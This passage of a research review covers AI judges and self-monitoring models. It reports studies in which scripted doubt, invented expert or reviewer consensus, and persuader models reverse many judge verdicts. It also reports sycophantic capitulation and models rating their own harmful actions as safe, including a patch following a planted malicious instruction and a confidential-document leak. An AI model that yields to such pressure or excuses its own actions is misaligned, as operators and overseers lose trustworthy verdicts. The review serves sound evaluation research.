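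Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule required. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule required, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far as required. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 73%. A change 2.58 times as large would lower it to 61%.

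The larger Gemma model and two OpenAI models behaved similarly in most respects. OpenAI's o1-preview doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the last two columns.

| Model | Changed under opposing advice, answer hidden | Same, answer visible | Weight on opposing advice (1 = Bayesian) | Weight on supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
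| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

Across all kinds of advice, o1-preview changed 42.6% of its earlier answers when it couldn't see them and 18.1% when it could. A small DeepSeek model couldn't use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it.

GPT-4o is the most worrying case for anyone who checks a judge by asking a follow-up question. It looked very stable when it could see its own answer and the advice was blank, changing only 0.7% of its answers, but it changed 83.8% under opposing advice. The opposing advice came with a stated accuracy and no argument, unlike a user who disputes a verdict in conversation.

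In the two Gemma models, the biases partly cancelled. When Gemma 3 27B saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its average confidence was within one percentage point of the Bayesian figure. This near match is a poor reason to show a judge its earlier verdict, because the biases cancel only when the judge has advice to overreact to. With blank advice, the same model was 14 points overconfident.

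Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But people can show a similar asymmetry. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalyzed nine experiments in which 176 people judged the average color of eight shapes. When rating their confidence, the participants gave too much weight to the shapes that conflicted with their choice.

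### Rating its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check their own actions, such as a coding agent that writes a patch and then decides whether it is safe to merge. The researchers had ten models rate code patches, tool use and other outputs in three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second format, the model rated an action from its own previous turn, and in the third, it produced the action and rated it in the same turn.

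Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Models also sometimes rated an action more harshly when it was in their own turn, but this was five to ten times rarer.

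For some patches, software tests showed whether the patch worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn, and 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn. It fell because the models inflated the ratings of their broken patches the most. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed it.

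When the patches came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the prompt placed them in the judge's own turn. A developer who tests a judge on a stored set of other models' patches could therefore miss the problem. Giving the judge more room to reason had no consistent effect.

These results concern a judge's own action, whereas a judge that reconsiders a grade is usually reviewing its verdict on somebody else's work. If models favour whatever they have produced, they should favour their verdicts too, but the main experiments didn't test this. In the closest test, models rated every option in a multiple-choice question, chose one and then rated them all again. The chosen option tended to gain more than the others, although this effect was weaker and varied more between models. Seven of the ten judges were harsher on average towards essays they hadn't written when the prompt presented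 those essays as theirs. Gemma's tendency to keep its first answer is better evidence about verdicts, since choosing between two latitudes is much like choosing between two outputs.

### What makes an earlier decision stick

In all three studies, a record of an earlier decision or action changed a model's judgement of unchanged material. The findings differ on how much it matters whose record it is. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 followed labels it hadn't produced. By contrast, Gemma's bias disappeared when the prompt attributed Gemma's answer to another model. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who had written a patch changed the ratings by at most about half a point out of 10, and that the patch's place in the conversation mattered far more.

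Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, isolated the effect of placing an answer in the model's own turn. They put each of the four options from multiple-choice questions either there or in the user's message. Six open-weight models then rated how likely the option was to be correct. On average, they were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the option was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Most of these options were wrong, so a model can be overconfident in an answer it didn't choose.

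Two effects could reconcile these findings. Any visible verdict can act as an anchor, and the model gives extra weight to an answer in its own turn unless the prompt clearly says that the answer came from elsewhere. These effects don't explain why Gemma ignored another model's answer while GPT-4.1 followed another model's label. The results may differ because Gemma's prompt said the other model's accuracy was unknown and invited Gemma to change the answer, whereas GPT-4.1 received the label as plain metadata. Neither study tested this explanation.

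The direction of the bias also varies. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores, which made the judges harsher, while the models in Khullar and colleagues' study became more lenient, so an operator can't correct the bias by adding or subtracting a constant. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that the size of the bias depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and on how much context the model kept, and that the bias may be weaker in larger models. All the models in the three main studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may behave differently.

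Newer models do show a related bias. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts on other items affect the next one. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed code, moderated comments and assessed meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items. When nine in ten of the earlier verdicts were the same, the next verdict shifted towards them by about five percentage points on average. The shift was about twice as large, relative to the normal variation, on items where the model was already unsure. It was as large after 5 earlier items as after 50.

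Some of that shift could be sensible, since a batch full of bad code makes it more likely that the next item is bad too. If that were the reason, though, fifty bad items should shift the verdict more than five. The size of the effect is uncertain because about 7% of the responses gave no readable verdict. If all of those would have gone against the trend, the effect could be close to zero. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of software engineering coursework, also found that earlier exchanges affected grades, and it recommends marking each submission in a separate session.

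### When an earlier verdict is evidence

An earlier verdict can be evidence as well as an anchor. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) distinguishes reference information, which may help establish whether an answer is correct, from social cues, which can sway a judge without giving reliable evidence. A verdict can be either. "Fail, because step 3 divides by zero" gives the next judge a reason it can check. A bare "2 out of 5" gives no reason, but it is still evidence if it came from a judge with a good record or from one that saw material the new judge lacks.

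Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels for the compliance messages, so the labels could hurt its accuracy but not improve it. In real use, the classifier would have labeled 219 of the 441 messages correctly. GPT-4.1 labeled 215 correctly on its own, so there was little reason to trust its judgment over the classifier's.

On the 222 errors, showing GPT-4.1 the label made it repeat that label on 35 more messages and make 23 fewer corrections. If showing correct labels had the same effect on the other 219 messages, GPT-4.1 would have gained about 35 right verdicts there, and its overall accuracy would have risen from 49% to about 51%. Showing a judge its earlier verdict can therefore prevent half of its corrections and still make it slightly more accurate overall. This depends on how often the earlier verdicts are right, which an operator can check on a sample with known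 answers.

A judge's own earlier verdict on the same material deserves less weight, because it comes from just another run of the same judge. The judge should not become more confident, as Gemma did, only because it sees that it has answered before.

The confidence stored with a verdict may not help much either. In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide separately whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". For four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When these models rated their confidence using verbal labels, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was only 0.53 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The probabilities the models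 assigned to their answers did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Four reasoning models also showed the gap between commitment and correctness. A stored confidence of 95% may therefore mostly predict that the first judge would give the same verdict again.

Showing the earlier verdict also makes the second one less informative. With blank advice, Gemma repeated every answer it could see, right or wrong, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence that the answer was right. If a fresh judge reaches its verdict before seeing the first, the operator can combine the two and weight each by its judge's record. Once the second judge has seen the first verdict, the operator can no longer tell how much of their agreement is independent.

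## What happens when someone disputes the verdict

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten language models classification questions and then challenged each answer with a line such as "I don't think so, are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. It is a particular problem in an AI judge, because anyone who wants a better mark has a reason to object.

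### Challenges aimed against the verdict

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. A rerun changed 2 of the 200 verdicts (1%), and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. Some messages only expressed doubt, some said that outside experts disagreed, and some gave reasons. These challenges reversed 49% of the verdicts overall, and the appeals to experts reversed 74%.

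Reruns alone would have made these judges look extremely reliable. Their stated confidence was no sign of the problem either, since it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100. On the 86 pairs with human preferences, the judges agreed with people 67% of the time at first, but only 48% of the time after an appeal to experts. Across all the challenges, they reversed 54% of the verdicts that people disagreed with and 45% of those that people agreed with, so their reversals were only slightly better than indiscriminate.

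In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without looking at the judge's verdict, so about half of the messages named the answer the judge had already chosen. Reversals fell to 19.4% overall and to 31.7% for messages that appealed to experts.

A fall in the reversal rate was to be expected. If only opposing messages had any effect, and they worked 49% of the time as before, about 24% of verdicts would have changed. But every reversal would then have been a move to the named answer. The named answer matched the judge's choice 51.3% of the time before any challenge, so the 19.4% of verdicts that were reversed would have raised that figure to about 71%. It ended at 49.4%. The challenges led judges to change their verdicts but did not, on balance, move them towards the named answer.

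These figures imply that about 9% of all verdicts moved to the named answer and about 11% moved away from it. The judges abandoned a verdict roughly as often after a message supporting it as after one opposing it. Perhaps the messages sounded like objections even when they named the judge's own choice, especially if they mentioned experts who disagreed.

With only two answers to choose from, a judge that drops its verdict for any reason ends up giving the answer the challenger wanted, so the 49% figure doesn't show that a challenger can move a judge to any answer they like. The figure may also depend heavily on the details of the test, because opposing messages in the second test reversed only about 18% of verdicts. Still, someone who disputes a bad mark only needs the judge to abandon it, whether because it was persuaded or because it was confused.

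Dutta and Moharir also compared the judges' explanations before and after a reversal. The wording overlapped by only 23% on average, which they read as a sign that the judges were making up reasons afterwards. The low overlap is weak evidence of this, since honest explanations for two different verdicts would also differ.

### Six levels of pressure

*Jagged Judges* covers more models and more kinds of challenge. Its nine judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, assessed whether responses were safe, whether text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, and whether political answers hedged or refused. Each judge gave both yes/no verdicts and five-point scores, which made 14 tasks in all.

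The table describes the six levels of pressure and gives the average share of verdicts reversed after one challenge and after ten.

| Pressure | What the judge receives | Yes/no verdicts | Five-point scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | A request to reconsider, without reasons | 14.0% → 26.7% | 0.5% → 12.3% |
| Argument | One argument for the opposite verdict | 19.4% → 24.0% | 5.8% → 10.0% |
| Expert | An argument credited to an expert with 15 years' experience | 21.5% → 26.0% | 6.2% → 12.7% |
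| Consensus | Three arguments, supposedly from independent reviewers | 32.3% → 43.5% | 22.0% → 39.6% |
| Rotation | The four tactics above, in random order | 21.7% → 37.1% | 8.5% → 23.7% |
| Persuader | New arguments from an AI model that reads the judge's replies | 30.5% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 44.5% |

The study's headline figures are higher, at 25–71% for scripted challenges and 62–91% for the persuader. The scripted range matches the results for consensus pressure on yes/no verdicts, which ranged from 25% for toxicity to 71% for spotting AI-written text. Milder challenges had much less effect. A single argument, even when repeated for ten turns, changed only 2–3% of the five-point safety scores.

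The range for the persuader counts a verdict as reversed if any of three persuader models reversed it. In a single dispute, with one persuader working alone, about half were reversed. The higher range is the better guide to what a determined objector could achieve by trying several models.

Crediting an argument to an expert added only about two percentage points to its effect on yes/no verdicts. This seems to contradict Dutta and Moharir, who found that appeals to experts worked best. But the Meta judges received an argument either way, so the expert's credentials may have added little to the argument's own effect. Consensus pressure was much stronger, but those messages contained three arguments instead of one, so the study can't separate the effect of more reviewers from the effect of more arguments. Repeating the consensus claim also worked better than rotating through all four tactics.

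Developers sometimes use the same model to produce work and to judge it. Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at persuading itself, reversing 70% of its own verdicts compared with 47% for other companies' models. Grok 4.1 with reasoning showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for its own verdicts and 36% for other companies' models.

The researchers deliberately chose borderline items, which raised most of these rates. On a random sample from one safety dataset, consensus pressure reversed 16% of yes/no verdicts, compared with 29% on the borderline items. The rate for the persuader stayed at about 70%, so sustained argument also worked on ordinary cases, at least on that task.

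Comparisons between companies are unreliable because the researchers switched reasoning off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models but left it on for both Gemini models and one version of Grok. Averaged over the six levels, the three judges with reasoning on kept 79–81% of their verdicts, while the other six kept 42–70%. Grok 4.1 kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without it. That is only one pair of models, but it suggests that switching reasoning off caused some of the reversals.

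The study has no human baseline either. A human moderator who heard that three colleagues disagreed might also back down, and often should. The judges could not have known that the reviewers were invented.

### Yes/no verdicts and five-point scores

After one challenge, yes/no verdicts were far more likely than scores to reverse, partly because the study counted a score as reversed only once it had moved at least two points. If a judge concedes one point at the first challenge and another at the fourth, the reversal is counted only at the fourth. A yes/no judge can't make a small concession, and it tended to reverse at once or not at all. Scores changed more gradually, and after ten turns of consensus pressure the two formats had nearly the same reversal rate.

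The format also affected the direction of the reversals. Yes/no verdicts moved more often towards the stricter answer, such as "unsafe", while scores moved more often towards the lenient end. The same content might therefore do better on appeal under a five-point rubric than under a yes/no one. There were exceptions, such as one safety dataset where only 23% of the yes/no reversals under consensus pressure were towards "unsafe".

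These shares partly reflect the judges' original verdicts, since a judge that has marked nearly everything unsafe has few verdicts it could reverse to "unsafe". Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, avoided this problem by counting only judges that disagreed with the label urged on them. These judges switched 75% of the time when six invented peers called an item unsafe, but only 17% of the time when the peers called one safe. The two figures come from different items and the judges were small open-weight models, but the gap is large. An objector would have found it much easier to get harmless content blocked than harmful content approved.

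In the Meta study, 56–63% of reversals under the first five levels of pressure replaced a right verdict with a wrong one, as did 70% of those won by the persuader. Corrective reversals significantly outnumbered these corrupting ones in only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure. The judges may have started with more right verdicts than wrong ones, so these shares don't show that they gave up right verdicts more readily.

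### The same argument from a user or side by side

A judge that accepts an objection may be responding to the argument or to the fact that a user is objecting. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) separated the two. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered multiple-choice questions. The study paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, then either presented the conflicting answer as the user's rebuttal or showed both answers side by side in a new prompt and asked which was more accurate.

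The researchers challenged right first answers with a wrong opposing answer and wrong first answers with a correct one, so accepting the opposing answer was a mistake only when the model's first answer was right. The table gives the average rates at which models accepted the opposing answer.

| How the model met the opposing answer | Accepted when its first answer was right | Accepted when its first answer was wrong |
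|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning cut | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Rebuttal giving only the answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A short comment on the point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

With full reasoning in both cases, the models gave up 45% of their right answers when a user disagreed, but only 31% in a side-by-side comparison. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. Only GPT-4o mini was more easily swayed in the side-by-side comparison. The overall pattern is surprising because models tend to be more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn. The user's disagreement evidently outweighed that confidence.

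The models also separated good objections from bad ones best in the side-by-side comparison, where they accepted correct answers 24.6 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. The gap was 21.1 points with the full rebuttal and 17.1 with "The answer should be C."

The models accepted the bare answer 24% of the time overall and "The answer should be C" 84.5% of the time, though the two contain the same information. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual, assertive language. But the more formal rebuttals also told the model to weigh the new material against its earlier analysis. "The answer should be C" did not, and some models may have read it as an instruction.

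The quality of the argument did matter. Another model scored the reasoning on both sides in 319 of the disputes. On average, the side the model ended up on had the higher score, whether it changed its answer or kept it. The models were answering exam questions, not grading outputs, and they date from 2025 or earlier.

AI reviewers of scientific papers, whose work is much closer to judging, show a similar weakness. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI reviewer criticised papers and then received a confident rebuttal with no new evidence. It raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered none. The increase was about as large for rejected papers as for those chosen for talks. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers performed worse after reading rebuttals on a set of papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR.

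Human reviewers also change their scores, but they seem to pay more attention to what the rebuttal contains. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that rebuttals with evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague or generic defences. The reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores also strongly predicted a change. The study didn't include an experiment with empty rebuttals, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

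### Which verdicts move

An operator would like to know in advance which verdicts are likely to change when disputed. The Meta researchers compared three possible warning signs: the size of the nine judges' majority before any challenge, how consistently a judge repeated its verdict on reruns, and whether the verdict stayed the same when the order of the opposing arguments changed.

The size of the majority was the best predictor of reversal. Its rank correlation with the reversal rate averaged −0.59, where −1 would mean that a larger majority always went with fewer reversals. The correlation was negative in all 84 combinations of task and pressure. Reruns and order changes were weaker predictors, with correlations averaging 0.42 and 0.37 in absolute value, but they cost less because they need only one judge. The same nine models supplied both the majorities and the reversals, so a panel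 of different models might predict less well.

Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern with just two judges. Challenges reversed 43% of verdicts on pairs where the judges had agreed and 75% where they had disagreed, although the second group had only 17 pairs. Reversals were also more common where humans disagreed. In the Meta study, consensus pressure reversed 27% of yes/no safety verdicts on items where human annotators had been unanimous and 37% where they had split.

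An objection also has more effect when a model's own answers are inconsistent. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models 21 times whether the action in a short moral story was wrong, then replayed one of the answers with and without an objection. The objection raised the rate at which models changed their answers by almost 40 percentage points more on stories where a model's answers had been divided than on those where all 21 had agreed.

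Unanimous answers still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most, because most of the 240 stories had unanimous answers. An operator who protected only the uncertain verdicts would miss many of the reversals.

An operator can infer much less from agreement among judges once they have all seen the same objection. Hu and Qu tested this by taking a majority vote of their six safety judges. When the judges worked alone, the panel wrongly flagged 22% of harmless items. When the prompt listed six peers who all abstained, the panel flagged 43%. When the same peers called the item unsafe, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets.

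With the misleading message, the average judge wrongly flagged 87.5% of the harmless items, so the majority was almost certain to be wrong. A bigger panel would not have helped, because the message had pushed most of the judges to the same mistake. Four of the judges also changed "safe" to "unsafe" more often as the number of peers grew. One peer raised the rate by about 12 points, and six brought it to 96%.

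### Disputes that last many turns

In a long dispute, a judge may give in once and keep its new verdict, or it may keep changing its mind. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) saw a single model do both in *Conviction Without Evidence*. They gave it 60 five-option questions from the Italian medical licensing exam and used two levels of pressure from the Meta study.

When the model was told that three specialists agreed on another answer, it changed more than 94% of its answers at the first challenge, always to the option the specialists supposedly favoured. It then mostly kept that answer, averaging 1.9 changes over ten turns. When it was only asked whether it was sure, it changed its answer at the first challenge in more than half of cases and kept changing it afterwards, averaging 7.4 changes. The question gave no indication of which of the other four options was right, so the model had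 no obvious answer to settle on. Whoever controls the conversation can exploit this by ending it at a favourable verdict, just as a developer can rerun a judge and stop when it gives the verdict they want.

Felizzi and colleagues also replaced the medical image with a blank one in half of their tests. The model held to answers based on a real image no more firmly than to answers based on a blank one, so its firmness did not indicate whether it had evidence. A second model was much steadier and gave up only about a third of its answers to the supposed specialists. The scripts used the same words at every turn, which the first model often pointed out, so its later responses may partly be reactions to the repetition.

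To avoid repetition, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had Claude Sonnet 5 play a stubborn user who invented a new argument at each turn, for up to 25 turns. The user defended either a false factual assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, or a stereotype. The table shows how often four current or recent models had endorsed the false claim in their own voice by turn 5 and by turn 25.

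| Model | False facts | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% → 65% | 0% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% → 74% | 9% → 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% → 92% | 30% → 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 97% | 41% → 62% |

The figures for false facts include 2–8% of cases in which the model didn't state the correct position at the start. Even so, a test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst here, although it was one of the steadiest judges in the Meta study, so a model's resistance in one kind of dispute is evidently a poor guide to its resistance in another.

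Pressure was also much more effective when the simulated user could respond to the model instead of following a script. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the false facts within five turns of scripted pressure, compared with 50% when the user could respond. Positions weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, about twice the rate for logical ones. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.

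Three of the four models expose some of their reasoning. When they gave in, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50–87% of cases, depending on the model and type of claim. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models were choosing to please the user. At the least, the correct answer was often still available to the models, so an operator who can read a judge's reasoning might catch some bad reversals.

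An AI judge that gives in to one challenge may return to its original verdict after another. Dutta and Moharir challenged their judges three times in a row on 59 verdicts. After an expression of doubt, 10% of the verdicts differed from the original. That share rose to 39% after an appeal to experts, then fell to 19% after a message that gave reasons.

### Correcting an error or giving in

Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. On the moral stories, they compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the answer. How much a model yielded to one barely predicted how much it yielded to the other. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute moved them by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Claude Opus 5's answers didn't move under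 either, even on the stories where they were split.

A single reversal rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge, and the wording of the question can distort it further. When a model had to answer yes or no, pressure tended to shift its answer towards "no", whether it was asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. So pressure might make a judge more lenient when the question is "Is this response unsafe?" and stricter when it is "Is this response safe?"

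The stories had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers, but in different ways. Sonnet responded to most of the objections by redoing the calculation, which is what a judge should do. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% without an objection to between 70% and 91%, and 85–94% of the replies with working ended with the right answer. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

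Keeping its working in the conversation can help a judge hold a correct verdict. When Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn contained a full and correct derivation, objections made it only 4–6 percentage points more likely to abandon the answer. When the turn contained only the result and the verdict, the increase was 17–32 points. A derivation with an error also made the model more likely to keep a wrong answer when the user disputed it. The benefit for correct answers was less clear on a fresh set of problems, so a judge that keeps its reasons may change its verdict less often without being more accurate.

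## Whether a judge can find its own mistakes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could often correct its arithmetic when a user disputed it. A judge that could do this whenever someone told it to check its work would not need anyone to object. How well it can do so depends on whether the instruction comes alone, with the result of a test or calculation, or with a specific allegation to verify, such as "step 2 is false". Most of the research concerns models checking their own answers to questions, so it applies to verdicts only by analogy.

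### Checking again with nothing new

Early papers reported large gains from asking a model to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains disappeared once the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The models in the study answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

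| Model and test | First answer | Up to two reviews, with the answer key | One review, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 |

A program used the answer key to check each answer and asked for a review only if the answer was wrong. Right answers were never reviewed, so accuracy could not fall. Random guessing would have done almost as well under this rule. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing twice more at each missed question, without repeating an option, would get half of them right on average. That would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

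The effect would be even stronger for a judge with only two possible verdicts. If a program reopened only wrong verdicts, a judge that reversed every reopened verdict would score 100% without checking anything. An operator who tests how well a judge reviews its own verdicts must therefore reopen correct ones too.

Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which earlier papers had overstated the benefit. One was to ignore how many responses each method used. When several copies of a model debated mathematics problems, using nine responses per problem, they got 83.0% right, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But a majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2%.

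The other was a vague first prompt. In a test of writing under constraints, the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. The original paper reported that reviewing raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the missing instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and reviewing lowered it to 75.1. If a judge does better on a second look because only the second prompt contains the full rubric, the operator should put the rubric in the first prompt.

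Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research published up to May 2024. They classed studies that used the answer key as unrealistic, since anyone who has the key doesn't need the model's answer. Among the rest, they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, or when developers had used a lot of data to train it for self-correction. They concluded that models had more trouble finding mistakes than fixing them.

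### What newer models can do

More recent models do gain from a second look on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer and then revise without outside help. The tests included satisfiability puzzles, where the model must make each variable true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts, as shares of the answers that were wrong or right at first.

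| Model and test | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | 79% → 93% | 68% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple-choice reasoning | 39% → 43% | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam questions | 11% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
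| DeepSeek V3.1, expert exam questions | 13.5% → 20% | 17% | 63% |

On the satisfiability puzzles, both models distinguished their wrong answers from their right ones. On the expert exam, they abandoned most of their right answers but still improved, because few of their answers had been right. Many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, so this looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second look with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation alone.

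Some verdicts are also easier to check than others. A judge can reread step 3 of a proof to see whether it divides by zero, but has nothing definite to check in a helpfulness score.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, seem to check themselves constantly. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight such models, found where each solution first reached an answer, and tracked whether later checks changed it. More than 90% of these checks confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Checking after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

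The correction rate is low partly because many first answers were already right. But *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also found few corrections when it looked only at failed answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of them by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to the formatting.

Training a model on solutions that include checks may still improve its first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions with different numbers of checks. Models trained on solutions with six answers were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one, and nearly all of that gain was in the first answer. A judge that reasons at length may therefore give better verdicts without getting better at finding its remaining mistakes.

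### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't apply what it knows to its own work. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in two places. In one version, the error came at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model could then continue. In the other, the error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. For example, "The answer is 3" might follow the question "What is 1 + 1?" in either place.

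The errors ranged from simple slips like this one to faulty steps in longer mathematics problems, 2,047 items in all. Tsui defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message but only 28% of the time when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. These models were usually able to correct the error but left it uncorrected in their own reply.

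Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show someone correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which see many such examples in training, had little or no blind spot. Every item in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

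Tests with planted errors also don't show how many of its own mistakes a model could catch, because the planted errors are often ones it would never have made. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This may also explain why reasoning models readily correct planted errors but rarely change their own wrong answers. The mistakes left in a model's answer are the ones it missed while working, and it will miss many of them again when it rechecks.

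A judge that reconsiders a verdict is in a slightly different position from the models in either version of the test. The error is in its own earlier reply, but the judge is responding to a new message about it, so it can't simply finish what it was writing. Presenting the verdict as someone else's might remove some of the judge's bias towards its own work, but Tsui's results for real errors suggest that most mistakes would remain.

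### A second reading and a calculation

Suppose a model solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and correctly answers x = 17. The grader misreads the left side as 3x − 4, gets x = 9 and marks the answer wrong. If the operator asks the grader to check its verdict, it may misread the equation the same way and get 9 again. A program that substitutes 17 for x gets 39 on both sides, which shows that the model's answer is correct.

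The program helps only if it has the right equation. A grader that retypes the equation may enter 3x − 4, and the program will return 47 and 39, which seems to confirm the mistake. Copying the equation directly from the task is safer.

The check must also test the point in dispute. The flawed proof that 24 divides n³ − n for odd n has a true conclusion. A program that tries odd values of n will find that 24 divides the result every time, and a grader that relied on this would reverse a correct "fail". The program should instead look for a number divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24, and it will find 12 immediately. For the sound proof, it should look for a number divisible by 2 and 3 but not by 6. Divisibility by 2, 3 and 6 depends only on the remainder after dividing by 6, so trying the numbers from 0 to 5 is enough to prove that there isn't one.

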